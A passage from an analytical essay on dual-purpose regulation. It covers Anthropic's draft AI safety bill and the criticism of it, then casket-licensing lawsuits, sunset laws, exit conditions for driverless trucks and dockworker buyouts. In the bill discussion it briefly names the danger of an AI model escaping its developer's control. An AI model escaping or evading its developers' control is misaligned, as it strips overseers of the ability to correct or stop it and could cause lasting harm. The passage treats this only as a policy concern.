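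Under the first part, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a lab and its models. The lab could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Under that wording, an evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could lawfully wait until the end to report it.

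Under the second part, Commerce could seek to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce would have to make its own case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

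The word "imminent" could exclude serious dangers. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model would add a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, twice the bill's threshold, but a judge might well decide that a 1 percent annual chance is not imminent.

Commerce would also get less help from the court than agencies usually do. The Federal Railroad Administration kept its two-person train rule in 2026 because judges accepted sound reasoning without hard statistics. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft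 did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. That omission would matter because the costs of stopping a popular product are certain and easy to document.

The third part would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. State laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force. Hashim adds that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

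The FRONTIER Act would override most of the same state laws, but it would leave states that last power. It also sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim thinks the draft improves on FRONTIER with better rules on companies' security and provisions for models that escape containment or automate AI research. His main complaint is that under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

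Anthropic's own framework makes an even harsher comparison, because the company had published it only four months earlier.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators who meet published standards, possibly with a licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who pays them | Preferably the government or a common industry fund | The lab may pay |
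| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant risk | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe |
| Who may stop it | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI | Survive unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Fall |
| How the rules change | Yearly review, with a possible role for agency rules | Act of Congress |

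Under the June framework, the government could have banned a lab from releasing further models solely because the lab had hired an unqualified evaluator, without having to prove that a disaster was near. The framework also included the option of stopping a model first and letting a court reverse the order later.

### The company's replies

Safety advocates attacked the draft within hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model.

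Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied over the weekend in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He conceded that the wording on preemption needed to change, and said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court's role by comparing it with the law on urgent workplace dangers, but agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds came straight from California law.

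That last defence is weaker than it seems, because California uses the figures to define which risks a developer must assess and disclose. It is reasonable to require reports only on very large disasters, but the same figures are a much bigger obstacle when the government must prove that such a disaster is imminent before it can act.

The workplace comparison is fairer, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a judge to stop an imminent danger, and can get an order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, objected that a workplace accident is an ordinary harm, while losing control of an AI might be permanent. He wanted the government to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

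Amodei described new principles for legislation on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace overall. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. He wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). His position on state laws was now much closer to the June framework than to the October draft.

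On December 7, Anthropic's CEO said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language and that his team had gone beyond its intended task. He acknowledged mistakes in the process and said he had not read the draft himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

The explanation is believable, since chief executives often don't read draft bills. But it fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement, which presented the draft as Anthropic's proposals and urged Congress to act on them. The offices that received the draft also had no way to know that Amodei hadn't read it. The text a company gives legislators is better evidence of its influence on a law than its chief executive's essays. Wei and colleagues had noticed the same gap between companies' public and private positions.

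### Too strict for rivals and too weak for itself

If Anthropic wanted strict rules in order to exclude competitors, it would probably have asked for duties that burden others more than itself and opposed exemptions. Its request that evaluators get the same access as employees fits the first part, since it came just as Anthropic was starting to grant that access. But Anthropic also proposed the exemption for small companies, and the competitors its rules still cover are among the richest companies in the world.

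Anthropic's support for a strict Massachusetts bill suggests that it did not want weak rules for itself. The state senate considered requiring developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic sided with the bill and against Google and OpenAI. Excluding those two companies is not a likely motive either, because they can easily afford three evaluations a year. However, the October draft would have overridden a state law of this kind, which makes the endorsement less convincing.

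Disagreements with Anthropic held up an AI safety bill by Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* (2026), relaying a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose more to the public, but it objected to letting the Commerce Department seek an order against a model. It already made many such disclosures, so that requirement would have changed little for it, and the Commerce Department's power was the one it had most reason to fear. In September, sources told Gold (2026) that the senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

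Anthropic had a particular reason to fear the government, which, as Mowshowitz notes, had already taken down its Fable 5 model without any formal procedure. A company with that experience might sincerely want strong safety rules and also want a judge between itself and an administration it distrusts. Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought this fear explained much of the draft. But a judge could protect a developer from a political vendetta without ignoring the evaluators' findings, so the draft went further than that protection required.

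The two charges are compatible, because both would be true of a company that wanted everyone to have the duties it already performed and wanted officials to have little power to stop it. OpenAI followed a similar pattern in 2023, when it asked for licences on future systems while resisting obligations on its current ones.

The best evidence against this reading would be a rule that Anthropic adopts alone and at its own expense. In November the company promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests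 that investors did not expect the promises to be expensive. Lifland (2026), a forecaster who wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

### What the accusers stood to gain

When Sacks made his first accusation, he was a White House official with a career in venture capital, and lighter regulation tends to help the companies that venture capitalists fund. Marc Andreessen's firm, which had opposed SB 1047, helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund that also received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on electing candidates who favour lighter rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group on the other side. Both sums are large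 enough to raise doubts about why a candidate has suddenly become interested in AI policy.

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that readers should be sceptical of a man so heavily invested in AI when he calls for aggressive regulation. That standard is reasonable, and it applies equally to investors who call for less regulation.

Safety advocates had interests too, though weaker ones than the companies' financial stake. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so the October draft would have erased one of Encode's main achievements. Nat Purser, who argued that a federal law overriding the states must at least be able to evolve, works for AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies. The advocates' criticism is also more credible because the company they opposed had usually been their ally, and Calvin's main points about the court can be checked against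 the text of the draft.

### Whom the public trusts to make the rules

In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that U.S. companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. At least 21 percent must therefore have doubted both. Pew asked these questions in August 2024, before most of the events described here.

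Many people seem to want AI rules from a government they expect to do the job badly, perhaps because they think companies would do it worse. In the same survey, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. Few people in the Verasight survey thought that AI companies design their regulatory proposals mainly to protect the public. The audience for warnings from Amodei's company already suspects its motives, and the October draft gave that audience new reason to.

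### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that both companies and officials trust could ease that problem. Anthropic said it had given a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, the same access as an employee, and that it was talking to other organisations. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, so the company can end it.

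A law could make the arrangement compulsory, but the October draft would have let the lab choose and pay its evaluator. Its ban on payments that depend on the result solves only part of the conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a lab that renews the contract nine times out of ten. It can expect about $18 million in future fees. If a harsh report ends the relationship, the evaluator keeps this year's fee, as the law would require, but loses the rest. Mowshowitz pointed out that this evaluator might also be the government's only source of information from inside the lab.

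An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can affect their reports. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

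The danger of an AI model is harder to measure than emissions from a smokestack, and a second team can't repeat a judgement about risk the way it can repeat a measurement. The incentives are still very similar. In its June framework, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best ones at random. Published accounts of the October draft mention neither proposal.

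## Courts, sunset clauses and buyouts as ways to separate the two purposes

Paying auditors from a common fund removes a conflict of interest and leaves the audit in place. Other dual-purpose rules might also be changed to keep the public protection and drop the favour to incumbents. Judges can strike down a law that only protects a trade. Legislators can give a rule an expiry date or specify what evidence would end it. Employers or governments can openly pay workers for the jobs they stand to lose, so that nobody needs a safety rule to save those jobs.

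### Caskets in court

When a business challenges a regulation under the US Constitution, judges usually apply *rational-basis review*. They uphold the law if it has a rational connection to any legitimate purpose, even one that never occurred to the legislators. The government needs no evidence, and the challenger has to rule out every purpose a judge can think of. The legislators' real motives are irrelevant, so proving that a safety case was a pretext doesn't win the lawsuit. The challenger must show that protecting the trade is the only purpose left, and then persuade the judges that this purpose is not legitimate. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether protecting a trade is legitimate in lawsuits over who may sell caskets.

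Tennessee let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets, and getting a licence took two years and thousands of dollars. Nathaniel Craigmiles, a minister, and several others sued, and the Sixth Circuit struck the law down in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002). The Institute for Justice (2002), the libertarian law firm that represented Craigmiles, quoted the court's view that "protecting a discrete interest group from economic competition" is not a legitimate purpose.

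The Tenth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Powers v. Harris* (2004), which concerned a nearly identical Oklahoma law. Kim Powers and Dennis Bridges wanted to sell caskets over the internet. Oklahoma required casket sellers to have sixty college credits, an apprenticeship that included embalming 25 bodies, and premises with an embalming room, although the pair would never have handled a body. The trial judge found that less than 5 percent of the training related to selling caskets. Anyone could sell urns and gravestones, and sellers in other states could supply caskets to Oklahomans without a licence.

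Two of the three appeal judges held that protecting a local industry is legitimate in itself, unless it breaks a federal law or some other part of the Constitution. They argued that judges have no neutral standard for the public good, and that a consistent ban on protectionism would threaten the licences of doctors and electricians and every favour a state grants to attract employers. Timothy Tymkovich, the third judge, thought their view went much too far. He upheld the law only because the state's funeral board had used it against funeral directors who abused their customers.

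The majority advised Powers and Bridges to take their complaint to the voters. A bill to help sellers like them had already stalled in committee three times, as Stigler's theory would predict.

The Fifth Circuit's *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013) concerned 38 Benedictine monks in Louisiana. After Hurricane Katrina destroyed their timber, they began selling plain wooden caskets, like those they used to bury their own members, for $1,500 or $2,000. The state funeral board, where eight of the nine members had to be funeral directors or embalmers, ordered them to stop. To sell caskets lawfully, the monks would have needed a parlour for thirty people, embalming facilities and a full-time funeral director.

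The board said the law protected grieving customers and public health, and the judges compared that claim with the facts. Louisiana doesn't require a casket for burial, sets no standards for caskets, and lets residents build their own or order one from another state. Customers already pay a funeral director a compulsory fee of $3,000 to $4,000, which covers advice on caskets even if they buy one elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had found no evidence that independent sellers were causing customers significant harm. The judges struck down the restriction and rejected the Oklahoma ruling's reasoning. They held that a state may favour an industry only if doing so could also plausibly serve the public.

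Most dual-purpose rules would meet that condition. The same court had upheld a Houston taxi permit scheme that disadvantaged small companies, saying it would stand even if the city had partly wanted to protect the larger ones, because promoting full-service taxi firms was a legitimate aim. A law requiring an operator in every truck would probably survive too, because it is rational to think that a person might help. In 1932 the Supreme Court even upheld Texas truck limits that depended on how many railway stations a truck served, reasoning that a state may steer freight to the railways to spare its roads. In the railway crew cases, too, the Court left legislators to weigh the evidence.

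Stricter judicial review would catch more protectionism. Licensed professions would oppose it, but so would many people with no trade to protect, because of *Lochner v. New York*. In that 1905 case, the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, remarking that many laws passed in the name of health really had other motives. Judges who treat a second motive as proof of a pretext can strike down rules that do protect people. On March 9, 2026, the Court declined to hear a Massachusetts plumbing case that challengers hoped would make it rethink rational-basis review, according to The Buckeye Institute, a think tank that had urged it to do so.

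### Recent rulings on cars, hauliers and speech

Texas bars carmakers from selling directly to the public, so buyers must go through independent dealers. Lucid, which makes electric cars and has no independent dealers, sued, and the state's car dealers joined the case to defend the law. The Fifth Circuit upheld the ban in *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston* on September 4, 2026. Patrick Higginbotham, who had written the ruling for the monks, wrote this one too. The court's earlier decisions on car sales bound him, but he added a separate opinion explaining why he thought the reasoning was wrong, and another of the three judges recorded doubts.

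In *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston*, Higginbotham objected that the law's original purpose didn't fit Lucid. States began passing such bans in the 1930s because General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were exploiting their own dealers, for example by forcing them to buy cars they couldn't sell. Lucid has no dealers to exploit. The dealers' association replied that competition among dealers keeps prices down.

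Higginbotham thought dealers could raise prices instead, because the maker and the dealer each add a profit margin. Suppose a car costs $20,000 to build, nobody will pay $100,000 for it, and every $1,000 off that price brings in one more buyer. A maker selling directly earns most by charging $60,000 and selling 40 cars. If it sells through one dealer, it earns most by charging the dealer $60,000, and the dealer earns most by charging $80,000 and selling only 20. Rival dealers nearby would push the price back towards $60,000, as the association argues, but direct sales would have offered that price anyway.

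The challenge to Georgia's ban may depend on why legislators passed it, a question that federal judges refuse to ask. A 1992 amendment to the state constitution shields laws on the car trade from several kinds of challenge if legislators passed them "in order to prevent frauds" and similar abuses. A trial judge gave that phrase no legal effect. In *Lucid Group USA, Inc. v. State of Georgia* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that the phrase limits the shield, so the law is immune only if its purpose was to prevent such abuses. The justices sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which side must prove the purpose, which may settle the outcome.

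The details of the Georgia law give some support to Lucid's challenge. In 2015 legislators exempted electric car makers that were already selling in the state on January 1 of that year, a group that could only ever include Tesla. Sparing an existing business is fair to its owners, but if direct sales exposed buyers to fraud, they would do so no matter when the company opened its first shop.

Other challengers have tried state courts and free-speech law. In *A win in Montana Supreme Court for the right to earn*, Caruso (2026) reports a victory for Parker Noland. Montana had shut down his debris-hauling business within days because he lacked an official certificate that the public needed the service. Ward (2025), a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, describes a Nebraska man who may drive customers to the grocery store but needs his competitors' permission to drive them to a pharmacy. Requiring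 that permission does not make the trip safer, even if patients are frailer than shoppers.

The Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one in *Chiles v. Salazar* that lower courts had not looked hard enough at limits on what a licensed counsellor may say. In April 2026, however, it declined to hear two cases about licences for making maps, as Suderman (2026) reported. A company that Illinois stops from offering chatbot therapy might make the same free-speech argument, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

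### Boards run by the people they license

Antitrust law offers another way to challenge the protection of incumbents, based on who made the decision. ABMP's *NC Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* reports that by 2003, salons and spas in North Carolina were whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, and dentists complained to the state's Board of Dental Examiners. Six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists, according to DePaul College of Law's *Case Brief N C State Bd Of Dental Examrs v FTC*. The board sent 47 letters ordering the whiteners to stop.

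Six dental practices that agreed to drive out cheaper rivals would break the Sherman Act. When the FTC accused North Carolina's dental board of unlawfully excluding competitors, the board claimed the immunity that states have when they restrict competition as a matter of policy. The FTC rejected that claim, and in February 2015 the Supreme Court sided with the FTC six to three, according to Mintz's *No Active State Supervision, No Antitrust Immunity* (2015). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* explains that, for the immunity to apply, a state that relies on people active in a market to regulate it must actively supervise them. In practice, an official from outside the trade has to review the substance of a decision and be able to veto it.

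The Court did not decide whether salons whiten teeth safely, so a real safety rule could still stand if someone other than a competitor approved it. But there are two easy ways around the ruling. Legislators can reserve whitening for dentists by statute, which antitrust law does not reach. A state can also appoint a supervisor who signs off on everything with barely any review, as Cigna's doctors did when they spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. The dissenting justices also fairly objected that nobody could say how many practising members would make a board suspect. Removing practitioners from boards would solve that problem but lose their expertise. Professions would fight to keep their seats, and state officials have little wish to pay for supervisors.

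### Expiry dates and reviews

Since the 1970s about 36 American states have passed sunset laws, under which public agencies, including boards that license occupations, expire unless legislators renew them. Officials audit each board every few years and recommend whether to renew it.

In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, Thornton and Timmons (2015) searched forty years of records and found eight occupations that a state had stopped licensing.

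| Occupation and state | Licence ended | What ended it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturopaths, Virginia | 1972 | Only four licence holders remained | Bill to restore it failed |
| Private investigators, Colorado | 1977 | State supreme court | Voluntary licence from 2011 |
| Watchmakers, Wisconsin | 1979 | State abolished the board | No licence |
| Funeral directors, Colorado | 1981 | Audit and sunset review | Repeated attempts to restore it |
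| Barbers, Alabama | 1983 | State dropped the requirement | Licensed again in 2013 |
| Watchmakers, Minnesota | 1983 | Fewer than 100 remained | No licence |
| Egg candlers, Colorado | 1994 | Sunset review | No licence |
| Interior designers, Alabama | 2004 | State courts | Only the title is protected |

Judges ended two of the eight licences, and Thornton and Timmons credit sunset reviews with ending only two, both in Colorado. Most of the other occupations had too few members to defend their licences. Egg candlers, who check eggs against a light, were also dwindling in number, and the wholesalers who employed them already had good reason to want sound eggs.

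Reviewers rarely recommended ending a licence, and when they did, legislators usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, and Maryland's reviewers recommended the same for foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012. About half of the states with sunset laws later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time. Bills in several states to end a dozen or more licences at once also failed. Critics of Indiana's bill called it the "right to work for less" bill and complained that the state would lose more than $1 million in fees.

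Thornton and Timmons also cite the economist William White's explanation of why workers fight harder to keep a licence than they did to get it. A new licence usually exempts people already in the trade, so competition falls only as they retire, and pay rises slowly. When a state abolishes the licence, newcomers can enter at once, and pay can fall within months. Licensed workers therefore lose more in the first year after repeal than they gained in the first year of the licence.

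Sunset reviews have mostly failed to end licences, but that doesn't prove that most of the surviving licences are useless, and one of the reviews' successes turned out badly. Colorado's reviewers advised for decades against licensing funeral directors again. In October 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose, and the next year the state passed a law restoring licences from 2027. Inspections might have caught the problem sooner than an examination for new funeral directors, but legislators had let both weaken.

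Sunsets can also end a rule that nearly everyone wants. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend federal security standards for plants that store dangerous chemicals, but the standards lapsed in July 2023 because one senator objected to passing the extension quickly. The important choice is what happens when legislators do nothing. Most sunsets remove a rule by default, but the expiry of New York's temporary exemption for experienced nurse practitioners would bring supervision back. The Cicero Institute's bill tilts the default towards AI companies by requiring a two-thirds vote to restrict them but not to loosen the rules. Incumbents usually oppose sunsets, and so do safety campaigners who fear having to win the same argument every five years.

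### Writing the exit into the rule

An *exit condition* states in advance what evidence will end a rule. Unlike with an expiry date, supporters lose the rule if they are wrong about safety and can rely on keeping it if they are right. California's mileage phases are not quite exit conditions, because a company can complete the miles without showing that its trucks crash less than human drivers do.

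Suppose a law requires an operator in every heavy truck until driverless trucks have fewer injury crashes than ordinary trucks. If ordinary trucks have 50 injury crashes per 100 million miles, they would have 20 on average over 40 million miles. Chance would move that number up or down, so legislators might set the pass mark at 12 or fewer. Driverless trucks no safer than ordinary ones would meet that mark only about 4 percent of the time.

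If driverless trucks halved the crash rate, they would have about 10 crashes in 40 million miles and would pass the test 79 percent of the time. If they cut it by a fifth, they would have about 16 and would pass only 19 percent of the time, although they would prevent one injury crash in five. Those trucks would need about 290 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

Gathering enough data on deaths takes far longer. The table uses a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles for ordinary trucks, the same standard of proof, and a fleet of 1,000 trucks that each drive 500 miles a day.

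| What the driverless trucks achieve | Miles needed to show it | Time for 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many injury crashes | 40 million | 80 days |
| A fifth fewer injury crashes | 290 million | 19 months |
| Half as many fatal crashes | 2 billion | 11 years |
| A fifth fewer fatal crashes | 14 billion | More than 75 years |

A sunset condition based on deaths would keep the operators for decades even if the software were better, so a union that wanted a permanent rule could propose this condition and sound reasonable. Injury crashes are a sensible substitute, provided that a drop in minor injuries doesn't hide a rise in deaths. Legislators would also have to allow only one attempt or make the test harder to pass on repeated attempts, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about an 18 percent chance of passing the 40-million-mile test at least once in five tries.

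Companies could weaken the test by driving only on easy motorways in good weather, or by deciding for themselves which crashes count. A regulator would need to specify the roads, the crash definitions and the comparison group before the counting began. The comparison group should also include automated trucks with an operator on board, since the rule is about whether the operator helps.

The worst problem is that a rule can forbid the driving needed to meet its own exit condition, as the federal train rule largely does. Evidence from other states helps, and so would a limited number of permits for trucks without operators. Unions would object to the permits, and companies would object to the number of miles. Both would also have to say publicly what would change their minds, which neither has been eager to do.

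### Paying workers openly

In 1960 the longshore workers' union on the American West Coast and the shipping employers made the best-known bargain of this kind. The union's rules had limited most sling loads to 2,100 pounds and required men to handle some cargo twice. The double handling only created work. The load limit also created work, since smaller loads took more hours to move, but it was a safety rule too, because heavier loads and rushed work cause injuries.

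Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, the union gave up most of these rules and let employers bring in machines. In return, the employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years and promised not to lay off fully registered workers. A worker with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, or $220 a month for three years from the age of 62. The union kept the right to refuse unsafe work. Because the agreement covered jobs and safety in separate clauses, an employer who wanted a bigger sling load no longer had to argue with workers about whether their objections concerned safety or pay.

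The money went to people who already had secure jobs. Casual workers and the second tier of registered men, many of them younger, got little or nothing, and containers later eliminated much of the work they might have inherited. In 1971 the union struck for more than 130 days, partly over who would handle containers.

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024 and won a raise of about 62 percent over six years, taking the basic hourly rate from $39 to $63. In the contract that members ratified in February 2025, employers also agreed not to introduce fully automated equipment. They may add semi-automated cranes if they guarantee jobs alongside them. Unlike the 1960 employers, who paid to be free of work rules, these employers agreed to higher pay and also accepted a requirement to keep human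 workers. Importers, who took no part in the negotiations, will bear some of the cost until 2030.

A buyout can be cheap compared with the rule it replaces. One more year of Oregon's ban on self-service petrol cost drivers about as much as paying each extra attendant $27,000 to leave. Paying 200,000 truck drivers $50,000 each would cost $10 billion, less than the $16 billion a year employers would save in wages.

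Finding someone to fund a buyout is much harder in trucking than on the docks. The West Coast docks had one union and one employers' association. American trucking has hundreds of thousands of firms, most of its drivers don't belong to a union, and the developers of driverless trucks, who would profit most, don't employ the drivers. A levy of 10 cents per driverless mile could solve this. At 10 billion miles a year, it would raise $1 billion, enough for 20,000 payments of $50,000. The companies would resist the levy, union leaders would lose members and dues, and some taxpayers would ask why drivers deserve a payment that laid-off shop workers never got.

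Workers also have reason to doubt that politicians would keep paying. The main federal programme for Americans who lost jobs to foreign trade stopped accepting new applicants in July 2022 because Congress had not renewed its authorisation. Repealing a rule that requires a driver in the cab is harder to do quietly than cutting payments from a budget.

Buying out a rule's supporters can remove a useful protection along with the protected jobs, since the people who accept the money are often the only ones organised enough to defend the rule. But if truck drivers were paid in advance for the loss of their jobs, kept the money whatever lawmakers decided, and still said that a heavy truck needs a person on board, their opinion would be considerably more credible than it is now.
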